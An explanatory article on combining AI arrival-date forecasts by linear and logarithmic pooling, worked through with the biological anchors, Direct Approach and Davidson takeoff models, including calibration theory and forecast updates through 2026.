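# Linear and logarithmic pooling of AI arrival-date forecasts

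## The three forecasts and what combining them means

Linear and logarithmic pooling are two families of rules for merging several probability forecasts into one. AI forecasters apply them to arrival-date distributions, which give the probability that a technology will have arrived by each year and may leave some probability that it never arrives. The technology here is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, while logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of either the odds of arrival or the probabilities of arrival in separate periods.

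Between 2020 and 2023, researchers published three models that forecast the arrival date from computing power. Each estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, projects how much developers will be able to use, and finds the year in which the available computation first exceeds the requirement. Despite sharing this method, the models give median dates of 2052, 2043 and 2029. Someone deciding how much of a budget to spend before 2030 wants a single probability of arrival by that year, but the models give 8%, about 13% and 57%.

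Pooling uses all three forecasts rather than choosing one. It requires deciding how much weight each forecast gets and which formula combines them. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed timeline forecasts in 2023 and concluded that the combined date from very different models depends on the weights, and even more on the formula.

### Terms

The cumulative probability F(t) is the probability that the technology arrives by year t. For example, biological anchors, the oldest of the three models, has F(2050) = 0.47. F(t) cannot decrease as t increases. If it levels off below 1, the difference between 1 and that level is the never mass, the probability that the technology never arrives.

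Density is the rate at which F(t) rises. Biological anchors gives a probability of 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050, a rise of 39 percentage points over twenty years, so the average density is just under two points a year. A quantile is the date at which F(t) reaches a given probability. For biological anchors, the 10% quantile is 2031, the 50% quantile (the median) is 2052, and the 90% quantile is after 2100.

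The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p). A probability of 8% corresponds to odds of 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −2.44. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and 92% has log-odds of +2.44. The log-odds scale stretches out the ends of the probability range, so adding 0.28 to the log-odds raises 50% to 57% but raises 8% only to about 10%.

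A weight is one forecast's share of influence in the pool, and the weights sum to 1. Someone who trusts biological anchors twice as much as each of the other two models would use 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The choice of weights is separate from the choice of pooling method. To get weights for its 2023 review, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, then averaged the answers.

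### From a compute requirement to a date

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when a single project could afford the computation to train a transformative model. According to Epoch AI's visual summary, Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation went into "training" it. She uses six of the defensible answers, which are the anchors of the title. One counts all the computation that nervous systems performed over evolution, with a median of about 10^41 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). Another counts only what one brain performs between birth and age 32, which is about 10^28 FLOP after an upward adjustment. Three more start from a neural network with the brain's processing power and differ in how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether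 a change has improved it. The last assumes a model with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra spreads 90% of the probability over the six anchors and reserves 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

That gives a distribution for the computation required, assuming the algorithms of 2020. Cotra compares this with a projection of how much computation a project could afford. In this projection, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, and spending doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of the distribution that a project could afford in that year. Cotra argued that this overstates the chance of early arrival, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and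 understates the chance of arrival by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to TAI by then.

The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI turned into an interactive forecasting model in 2023, drops the brain and derives the requirement from a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a language model's prediction error falls with size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and E a floor that scaling cannot remove. As N and D grow, the other two terms shrink, the model's text comes closer to human text, and a judge needs a longer sample to tell them apart. Epoch AI set the bar at roughly the length of a scientific paper, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). It reasoned that AI which writes science indistinguishable from a scientist's could probably automate research. It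 also assumed, based on a guess from an internal poll, that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical judge. This lowers the requirement considerably, since a cruder imitation will pass. Because imitating humans may be an inefficient way to automate their work, the method yields an upper bound. Epoch AI corrected for this by shrinking the distance above 10^25 FLOP to five sevenths on the logarithmic scale, so that a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30.

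The model then simulates the growth of "effective" compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Each run draws values for spending growth, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and multiplies them to get effective compute. The probability of TAI by year t is the percentage of runs in which effective compute exceeds the requirement by then. Epoch AI revised the model several times. In October 2023 it raised its growth rates for investment and algorithms. In January 2024 it stopped rescaling the distribution to sum to 1 within this century. Before that change, the published curve was conditional on TAI arriving by 2100 and would have shown no probability for later dates. Epoch AI also warned that the output illustrates what extrapolation implies and is not its authors' overall opinion.

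Tom Davidson built the third model, the Full Takeoff Model (2023), on top of Cotra's framework while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. It starts from a median requirement of about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In Cotra's version, hardware and algorithms improve along fixed trends. Davidson makes them respond to research spending, with each further advance harder to find than the last, and lets spending accelerate as powerful AI comes near. His other large change is to model partial automation. Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. Between those two levels, AI speeds up research on chips and software, which brings full automation forward. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, presents the model as three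 linked production functions, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Repeated runs with randomly drawn inputs produce a distribution of dates.

### The figures

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Direct Approach | 57% | 85% | 91% | 2029 |
| Davidson | about 13% | about 58% | 89% | 2043 |

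All the entries in the first two rows are published figures, but only the last two are for Davidson's model. Its published quantiles for full automation are 10% in 2029.6, 20% in 2032.7, 50% in 2043.3 and 80% in 2070.3, and the entries for 2030 and 2050 are linear interpolations between those points at mid-year. Using the start or end of the year instead would change the 2030 entry to 11% or 15% and the 2050 entry by less than a point. Some of the published figures are for arrival "before" a year and others for arrival "by" it. Biological anchors rises from 8% to 10% between 2030 and 2031, so a year's ambiguity changes its figure there by about two points. The mathematical summary of Davidson's model also gives an older median of 2045 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. These differences are all small compared with the gaps between the rows.

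The forecasts span 49 percentage points for 2030 but only 13 for 2100. They broadly agree that transformative AI is likely this century but differ on whether it is likely soon.

Some pooling rules work on the probability of separate periods instead of the running total. Subtracting each column of the table from the next gives these, in per cent:

| Model | By 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Later or never |
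|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8 | 39 | 31 | 22 |
| Direct Approach | 57 | 28 | 6 | 9 |
| Davidson | 13 | 45 | 31 | 11 |

Each row sums to 100. The entries are total probabilities for periods of different lengths, not densities. The Direct Approach's 28% for 2031–2050 averages 1.4 percentage points a year, while its 6% for 2051–2100 averages 0.12. The last column covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all.

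### Three slightly different events

A pooled probability should be the probability of a specific event, but here it is hard to say exactly which one. Cotra's model estimates when the computation to train a transformative model will become affordable, though somebody would still have to train it. In Epoch AI's model, TAI arrives when effective compute passes the level at which a system's scientific writing should pass for a scientist's. This is also a compute threshold, but it is tied to a different test of ability.

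Davidson's event is more demanding. The *Takeoff speeds report*, which documents the model, defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain carries out, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary engineering and reorganisation would be profitable and take less than a year. The figures in the table are for full automation, which requires that AI can readily perform all cognitive tasks and that enough computing hardware exists to run it in place of every human worker. The workers need not actually have been replaced.

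So the average of the three rows for 2050 is not strictly the probability of any one event. Epoch AI's 2023 review gives the same caution about its own combined forecasts. The problem is smaller if the events are close together in time, and Davidson's results allow a rough check. In that model, the median date is 2043.2 for AI that can perform every cognitive task and 2043.3 for AI that could also replace every worker, so the hardware condition adds almost no delay. Lowering the threshold to a fifth of tasks makes the median only five years earlier, at 2038.3. By contrast, Biological anchors and the Direct Approach are 23 years apart. If the other models behave at all like Davidson's, most of the disagreement in the table comes from assumptions about compute, and only a small part from differences in definition. That is a reason to accept the mismatch when comparing pooling rules, but it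 would be a weak justification in a forecast meant to guide decisions.

The models also overlap. Davidson extended Cotra's framework, and Epoch AI describes the Direct Approach forecast as most similar to Cotra's. Agreement between any two of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent models.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

All three rows are historical outputs. They make a good test case because they are public, share a method and disagree widely, but two of them now look late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces most of the error to the growth rate of the effective compute behind the largest training runs. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra's main source on the subject had suggested. Growing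 by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the actual one. With the newer growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date around 2030. Pooling could not have corrected the error, because both forecasts contained it and so would any weighted average of the two.

Many forecasters have since stopped using brain comparisons. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) infers the compute requirement from trends in benchmark results, especially the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Its designers consider these trends better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

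Forecasts in 2026 still vary widely. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the average forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus in February was a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), surveyed in April and May, expected AGI much later. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it comes. Forecasts of slow progress have a poor recent record. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all underestimated it.

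The latest round of revisions began in November 2026, when the evaluation group METR reported that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the current acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) says that a naive extrapolation of this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) now forecasts that an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives a somewhat under 50% chance that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers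 in 2027, and complains that people who compare timelines are often talking about different things.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the revisions have gone too far. Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. Staff reports of working twelve times faster are hard to reconcile with a survey at OpenAI whose answers imply a factor nearer 1.3. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, so it cannot show how long it would then take to develop AI that beats experts at everything else.

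## Averaging the cumulative probabilities

The most direct way to merge several arrival-date distributions is to pick a year, look up the probability that each forecast gives for arrival by then, and take the weighted average. Doing this for every year produces the linear pool:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

The linear pool averages the cumulative probabilities F₁ to Fₙ from the separate forecasts, using weights w₁ to wₙ. None of these probabilities can fall as t increases, so their average cannot fall either and is always a valid arrival-date distribution. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the rule to Stone in 1961 and possibly to Laplace.

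The formula also describes drawing one model at random, with probability equal to its weight, and then drawing an arrival date from that model's distribution. The chance that the date is no later than t is w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …, which is the pool. Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture. On this reading, a weight of one third for biological anchors is a probability of one third that biological anchors is the model to believe. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends averaging for this situation, in which someone trusts the experts but cannot tell which of them to trust.

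Averaging the densities gives the same distribution as averaging the cumulative probabilities. The density is the slope of F(t), and the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, so f(t) = w₁f₁(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t). Averaging the probabilities of separate periods and then adding them up also gives the same F(t). Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) point out in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that only linear formulas carry over this way. A nonlinear formula changes form when converted from cumulative probabilities to densities, so logarithmic pooling has two separate rules.

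### The three forecasts with equal weights

The three models give probabilities of 8%, 57% and 13% for arrival by 2030, which average 26%. For 2050 they give 47%, 85% and 58%, which average 63.3%, and for 2100 they give 78%, 91% and 89%, which average 86%. Averaging the probabilities for each period gives 26% by 2030, 37.3% for 2031–2050, 22.7% for 2051–2100 and 14% for later or never. The first two add up to 63.3% and the first three to 86%, matching the cumulative averages for 2050 and 2100.

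Changing the weights moves these figures in proportion:

| Biological anchors / Direct Approach / Davidson | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 26% | 63% | 86% |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 22% | 59% | 84% |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 34% | 69% | 87% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 23% | 62% | 87% |

The choice of weights affects near-term probabilities more than long-term ones. Moving a tenth of the total weight from biological anchors to the Direct Approach raises the averaged probability of arrival by 2030 by 4.9 percentage points, but raises the probability for 2100 by only 1.3.

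With equal weights, the pooled probability is 26% in 2030 and 63.3% in 2050, so the median has to be interpolated. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, it gains 1.87 points a year and reaches 50% in about 2043. That estimate is probably slightly late. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists 18% by 2036 for biological anchors, and Davidson's published quantiles fill in part of that curve. Drawing straight lines through these extra points brings the pooled median forward to about 2042. The Direct Approach was also rising by seven points a year around 2030, so it probably gains most of its next 28 points early in the interval, which would bring the median forward by another year or two.

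The median of a linear pool generally differs from the average of the individual medians. In its 2023 review, Epoch AI linearly pooled five model-based forecasts, giving half the weight to the biological anchors forecast, which had a median of 2052. The pooled median was 2089. Most of the remaining weight went to two models that extrapolate from broad historical patterns and give only about a 20% chance of arrival by 2100. Such forecasts add little to the pool's cumulative probability in any year this century, so most of the 50% needed to reach the median has to come from the others.

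### What singles out the arithmetic average

A theorem from the early 1980s, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, supports the preference for plain averaging. As Dietrich and List report it, linear pools are the only rules that meet two conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes. The first, called eventwise independence, is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the forecasts give to that event. The second is that if all the forecasts are identical, the pool equals them.

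Eventwise independence lets a group settle the probability of arrival by 2050 without discussing any other date, and splitting "after 2050" into finer periods doesn't change the answer. But it also forces each forecast to have the same weight for every event. Someone might reasonably trust the Direct Approach more on the next few years and biological anchors more on the middle of the century. If they relied entirely on the Direct Approach for 2030 and on biological anchors for 2050, their probability of arrival would be 57% by 2030 and 47% by 2050, but a cumulative probability cannot fall over time.

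Linear pooling can also create a correlation that none of the forecasts contains. Suppose two models each treat a pair of events as unrelated, and one gives each event a probability of 20% while the other gives each 80%. With equal weights, the pool gives each event 50%. Two unrelated events at 50% would both happen 25% of the time, but the pool gives a 34% probability that both happen, the average of 4% and 64%. Dietrich and List count this as an objection to eventwise independence, though they also doubt that a pooling rule should always preserve judgements that events are unrelated. On the lottery reading the correlation makes sense, because seeing one event happen is evidence for the model that gave each event 80%.

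Another argument for the average uses squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). If transformative AI arrives by 2030, the three models have an average squared error of 0.596 and their linear pool has 0.548. If it does not, the figures are 0.116 and 0.068. Either way, the pool's error is 0.048 lower than the average for a randomly chosen model. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) proves that no other forecast can guarantee a larger improvement on this score, and that logarithmic pooling has the same property for the logarithmic score. The argument for the linear pool therefore depends on the case for using squared error, which barely distinguishes a probability of 1% from one of 0.1%. That makes little difference for the 2050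 figure but could matter a great deal to someone planning for an unlikely early arrival.

### Biological anchors is already a linear pool

One of the three forecasts is itself a mixture. Cotra did not choose among the six anchors but gave each a probability of being the right one:

| Anchor | Weight | Central requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 FLOP |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^32 FLOP |
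| Genome | 10% | 10^33 FLOP |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^37 FLOP |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 FLOP |

A horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change. Epoch AI gives it as up to 1,000 seconds of human-equivalent time for the short horizon, up to a million seconds for the medium and up to a billion for the long. Its summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons, but the weights above are Cotra's own. They add up to 90% because Cotra held back the other 10%.

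Cotra gave the evolution and long-horizon anchors less weight than the short- and medium-horizon ones because they fit the overall evidence less well. She gave the lifetime anchor the least weight. If it were right, a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft II, would already have had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI.

Each anchor implies an arrival-date forecast. Let Hₖ(c) be the probability, if anchor k is right, that c FLOP is enough, and let Cₖ(t) be the computation a project could afford in year t, adjusted for better algorithms. The adjustment differs between anchors because Cotra set a different ceiling on algorithmic progress for each. Then Fₖ(t) = Hₖ(Cₖ(t)) is the probability of arrival by year t under anchor k, and the published curve is the weighted sum of the six Fₖ.

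When one linear pool is included in another, the weights multiply. In the equal-weight combination of the three models, the medium-horizon anchor's weight is a third of 30%, or 10%, and the evolution anchor's is 3.3%. Merging the anchors first gives the same result as merging everything in one step. The choice of rule also affects the inputs, because the figures of 8%, 47% and 78% for biological anchors come from linear pooling and would be different under another rule.

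### Why disagreement widens the result

The lottery reading makes it easy to find the variance of the pool. Let μᵢ be the mean arrival date in forecast i and σᵢ² its variance. The average of the squared date in that forecast is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Across the lottery it is the weighted sum of these terms. Subtracting the square of the pooled mean μ leaves:

Variance of the pool = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the average variance within the forecasts, and the right-hand sum is the variance between their means. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves the equal-weight case. Since the right-hand sum cannot be negative, the pool's variance is at least the average variance of the forecasts, and it is larger whenever their means differ.

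If two bell-shaped forecasts are centred on 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of five years, the average variance within them is 25. Each mean is ten years from the pooled mean of 2045, so the variance between them is 100. The pooled forecast therefore has a variance of 125 and a standard deviation of 11.2 years, more than twice that of either original forecast.

The pool in this example has two peaks, with a density of about 4% a year around 2035 and 2055 but only 1.1% a year in 2045, a date that is unlikely under both forecasts. Two bell curves with equal weights and equal spreads produce separate peaks whenever their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and here the gap is four. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that linear pools can also be lopsided or fat-tailed even when every component is a bell curve.

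Both tails widen because a linear pool gives every event at least each forecast's probability multiplied by that forecast's weight. The Direct Approach gives a 57% probability of arrival by 2030, so the equal-weight pool of three models gives at least 19%, however low the other two probabilities are. Biological anchors similarly keeps the pool's probability of arrival after 2100 or never at 7% or more. For distributions with no upper limit on the date, *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proves that the pool's density in the far tail shrinks only as fast as that of its heaviest-tailed component.

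The average of the three published forecasts appears to have one early peak followed by a long shoulder, although the published figures are too sparse to rule out a second peak around 2040. According to Epoch AI, the Direct Approach forecast rises from 10% in 2025 to 50% in 2029, which by itself adds more than three percentage points a year to the pooled probability. The pooled probability then rises by an average of 1.9 points a year from 2031 to 2050 and by under half a point a year for the rest of the century.

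The variance formula requires finite means, so this calculation leaves out arrivals after 2100. It roughly approximates each forecast by placing each period's probability at one date near the middle of the period (2027, 2040 and 2075). Given arrival by 2100, the means are about 2053 for biological anchors, 2034 for the Direct Approach and 2050 for Davidson. The variance within the models averages about 280 square years, and the variance between their means is about 70. Although the medians are as much as 23 years apart, disagreement between the models accounts for only about a fifth of the pool's variance, and slightly less if the calculation allows for the spread within each period.

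In biological anchors, the two extremes, the lifetime and evolution anchors, produce over 70% of the variance between anchors, though they hold only 15 of the 90 percentage points of weight. This calculation measures variance in powers of ten of FLOP and treats each anchor's central figure as its mean. A small weight on a distant hypothesis can widen a linear pool considerably, even when it barely moves the middle.

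### Averaging calibrated forecasts gives an underconfident one

If the individual forecasts are calibrated, a linear pool of them is wider than the uncertainty warrants. The proof uses a test based on the cumulative probability that a forecast had given for the date when the technology arrived. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Their variance is 1/12. The forecasts are too wide if the values bunch around 0.5, because events keep landing in the middle of the distribution, and too narrow if the values pile up near 0 and 1.

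The pool's cumulative probability is the weighted average of its components' cumulative probabilities, so its reading is the weighted average of their readings. An average of several quantities with the same variance has a smaller variance than each of them, unless they are perfectly correlated. Perfectly correlated readings that each spread evenly from 0 to 1 would be identical, and then the forecasts would not really differ. So if each component's readings have a variance of 1/12, the pool's readings have a smaller variance. They bunch towards the middle, which indicates underconfidence.

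The effect can be large. Suppose each of many technologies arrives in the year 2045 + a + b, where a and b are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten years. One forecaster knows a and the other knows b, so someone who knew both could name the year exactly. Each forecaster gives a normal distribution centred on their best guess, and both are perfectly calibrated. The cumulative probabilities they assign to the true date are independent. The true date falls below the pool's 10% quantile only when these two probabilities average less than 0.1, which happens 2% of the time, and it exceeds the 90% quantile equally often. The pool's 80% interval therefore contains the true date 96% of the time.

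Hora proved in 2004 that a nontrivial average of two different calibrated density forecasts cannot be calibrated, and Ranjan and Gneiting addressed yes-or-no events in 2010. For example, suppose a yes-or-no event starts at 50% and two forecasters each have an independent clue that raises it to 80%. Each clue multiplies the odds by four, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. Gneiting and Ranjan then combined these results, extended them to any number of forecasts and proved that the averaged forecast is always too wide.

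They also showed that better weights can't always fix the linear pool. If all the forecasts are too wide, for example, no weighted average of them can be narrow enough. They prefer to pass the pool's cumulative probability through an adjustable curve, the cumulative form of a beta distribution, which can narrow or widen the result. The curve changes nothing when both of its parameters are 1, but when both are 2 it turns the equal-weight figures of 26%, 63% and 86% into 17%, 70% and 95%. Choosing the parameters is difficult. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), which applies this method to forecasts of when a weather event will happen, estimates them from past cases, but there are no past cases of transformative AI to use.

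### If the models are overconfident

The theorem assumes calibrated components, and nobody has shown that any of the three models is calibrated. If their forecasts are too narrow, the extra width from pooling may correct this. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest this as an explanation for the linear pool's success in practice, where component forecasts are often too narrow. *Forecast combinations* reports that Hora (2004) also found that pooling overconfident forecasts can improve their calibration.

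Overconfidence is common among people. Cooke analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts gave probability distributions for quantities in their own fields, including some whose true values were already known. Only 26% of the experts passed a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level, while the equal-weight linear pool of each panel passed in 47 of the 49 studies. Most of these studies had only 10 to 20 test questions, so a pass does not prove good calibration, but the difference between the pools and the individual experts is hard to dismiss.

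It is less clear that the three compute models are overconfident. Cotra's caveats about early and late arrival imply that the biological anchors distribution is too wide. Epoch AI similarly warned that extrapolative models like the Direct Approach may give wider distributions than models that simulate the underlying economics, and may overstate the chance of very late arrival. However, effective compute has grown far faster than Cotra and Davidson expected, which suggests that their inputs were too confident.

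Pooling does little to correct an error that the models share. *Forecast combinations* notes that when experts are both overconfident and similar to one another, their linear pool may remain overconfident. An equal-weight pool of biological anchors and Davidson, which share the slow growth rate, gives 10.5% by 2030. Adding the Direct Approach raises the figure to 26%. The correction comes from including a forecast that differs from the others, and the size of that difference need not match the error. So the reply weakens the objection that a linear pool must be too wide, but doesn't establish that its width is right.

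### Averaging dates instead of probabilities

The alternative to averaging the probabilities for a given year is to average the years in which the forecasts reach a given probability. If Qᵢ(p) is the date at which forecast i reaches probability p, the quantile average is Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p). This is easy to compute when forecasters publish only a few quantiles, and Cooke lists the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub among the users of this method.

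Applied to the two bell curves centred on 2035 and 2055, the methods give very different results:

| | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Standard deviation | Probability of 2040–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 2029 | 2035 | 2041 | 5 years | 16% |
| Late forecast | 2049 | 2055 | 2061 | 5 years | 16% |
| Linear pool | 2031 | 2045 | 2059 | 11.2 years | 16% |
| Quantile average | 2039 | 2045 | 2051 | 5 years | 68% |

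The quantile average is a single bell curve, halfway between the two originals and just as narrow. Each forecast gives a 16% chance of arrival between 2040 and 2050, but averaging the dates raises that to 68%. This is sensible if both forecasters are looking at the same process and their errors roughly cancel. If one is right and the other is wrong, averaging the dates puts most of the probability on years that both consider unlikely.

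Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the same mean, but that the quantile average has the lower variance. Cooke shows that the gap can be so large because the variance of a quantile average never exceeds the average variance within the forecasts, so it includes no term for disagreement between their means. Moving the later forecast from 2055 to 2155 would shift the quantile average by fifty years but leave its standard deviation at five years.

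The quantile average's narrowness helps if the individual forecasts are too wide and hurts if they are not. In Cooke's 49 studies, the quantile average failed the calibration test in 28, compared with 2 for the linear pool. But the quantile average was roughly twice as informative, and on a score that multiplies calibration by informativeness the two were nearly the same, at 0.14 and 0.15. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging along a slanted line, as a compromise between averaging probabilities vertically and averaging dates horizontally, and this gives the same mean as either method.

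For the three AI forecasts, the quantile average gives a 10% date in the middle of 2028, while the linear pool reaches 10% in about 2026. The medians are close, at 2041 and about 2043. The quantile average can't be calculated at 90%, because the Direct Approach reaches 90% in 2084 but biological anchors and Davidson do so only after 2100, if at all.

A forecast that levels off at 60% never reaches 70%, so its 70% quantile is effectively infinite rather than missing. Any average that includes an infinite date is infinite, however small that date's weight. The quantile average therefore reaches 70% only if every forecast with a positive weight does, and its never mass equals the largest never mass among those forecasts. Even if the forecast that levels off at 60% has a weight of only 1%, the quantile average has a never mass of at least 40%. In a linear pool, the same forecast would add 0.4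 percentage points of never mass.

Very late dates distort a quantile average nearly as much as infinite ones. One of the five models in Epoch AI's review had a weight of 3% and a median after the year 3000. In a quantile average, it would make the pooled median at least 28 years later than if its median had been 2052, the biological anchors median. Even a 1% chance that AI never arrives makes the mean arrival date infinite under both methods.

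## Averaging the log-odds of arrival by each year

The odds pool, like the linear pool, works on one year at a time, but it averages log-odds instead of probabilities. The calculation for a year t starts by converting each forecast's cumulative probability into odds, Oᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t)/(1 − Fᵢ(t)). The next step is to take their weighted geometric mean, which means raising each forecast's odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results:

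O(t) = O₁(t)^w₁ × O₂(t)^w₂ × … × Oₙ(t)^wₙ

The last step converts the pooled odds back into a probability, F(t) = O(t)/(1 + O(t)). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ln O(t) = w₁ ln O₁(t) + … + wₙ ln Oₙ(t). Pooling by the geometric mean of the odds is therefore the same as pooling by the arithmetic mean of the log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log-odds as perhaps the most natural way to think about logarithmic pooling.

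Averaging the log-odds for every year always produces a valid arrival-date distribution. Each forecast's odds, Fᵢ(t)/(1 − Fᵢ(t)), never fall as t increases, because Fᵢ(t) never falls. Raising the odds to positive powers and multiplying them together preserves this, and so does converting the pooled odds O back to a probability, O/(1 + O). The pooled F(t) therefore never falls, and it stays between 0 and 1.

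Gneiting and Ranjan treat rules like this as members of one family. Each rule applies a continuous, strictly increasing function h to each forecast's cumulative probability, averages the results and then applies the inverse of h. The family includes the linear pool, where h leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the odds pool, where h converts them to log-odds.

### The three forecasts with equal weights

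For 2030, the three forecasts have odds of 0.087, 1.326 and 0.149. Their product is 0.0172, and the cube root of that gives pooled odds of 0.258. The pooled probability is therefore 0.258/1.258, or 20.5%. The table shows the same calculation for all three dates, with log-odds in brackets.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% (−2.44) | 47% (−0.12) | 78% (+1.27) |
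| Direct Approach | 57% (+0.28) | 85% (+1.73) | 91% (+2.31) |
| Davidson | 13% (−1.90) | 58% (+0.32) | 89% (+2.09) |
| Average log-odds | −1.35 | +0.65 | +1.89 |
| Odds pool | 20.5% | 65.6% | 86.9% |
| Linear pool | 26.0% | 63.3% | 86.0% |

The two pools differ most in 2030. On the probability scale, the Direct Approach's 57% is far above the other two forecasts and raises the average. On the log-odds scale, 57% is close to zero, while 8% and 13% are strongly negative, so the two lower forecasts have more effect. Switching from the linear pool to the odds pool lowers the 2030 figure by 5.5 percentage points. Moving about a ninth of the total weight from the Direct Approach to biological anchors within the linear pool would lower it by the same amount.

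The same straight-line interpolation as before puts both medians in late 2041 or early 2042, only about a month apart. Around that time, Davidson's forecast is close to 50%, and the other two are about equally far above and below it.

Leaving the probability scale matters more than which scale replaces it. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* proposes a similar method, Gaussian pooling, which replaces log-odds with the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a bell curve reaches the given cumulative probability. The full method has a shift and a spread parameter, which forecasters estimate from past cases. Without these adjustments, it gives 21.6%, 65.1% and 86.7% for the three AI forecasts, within about one percentage point of the odds pool.

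Pooling whole distributions requires a probability for every year, but most published forecasts consist of a few points. When Atkinson added a forecast by Samotsvety, a team of successful competitive forecasters, to Epoch AI's 2023 review, he fitted a cumulative gamma distribution curve to each member's forecast. He then took the geometric mean of the members' odds of arrival by each year. The result was 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, close to the team's own aggregate.

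Epoch AI used the same procedure for five judgement-based forecasts, with weights from 8% to 40%, and got 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. Applying the odds pool to the rounded figures in its table gives 24%, 57% and 88%, while the linear pool gives 24%, 57% and 85%. The two rules give nearly the same results for 2030 and 2050 because the five forecasts are fairly close together. They differ for 2100 mainly because Cotra's personal forecast (separate from the biological anchors model) gives 97%, and a probability that close to 1 has more influence on an average of log-odds than on an average of probabilities.

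### Probabilities of separate periods

The odds pool's probability of arrival within a period can only be found by subtracting the probability of arrival before the period from the probability of arrival by its end. For 2031–2050, this is 65.6% − 20.5%, or 45.1%. The three forecasts give that period 39%, 28% and 45%, so the pooled probability is at the top of their range even though the pool averages their log-odds at both ends of the period.

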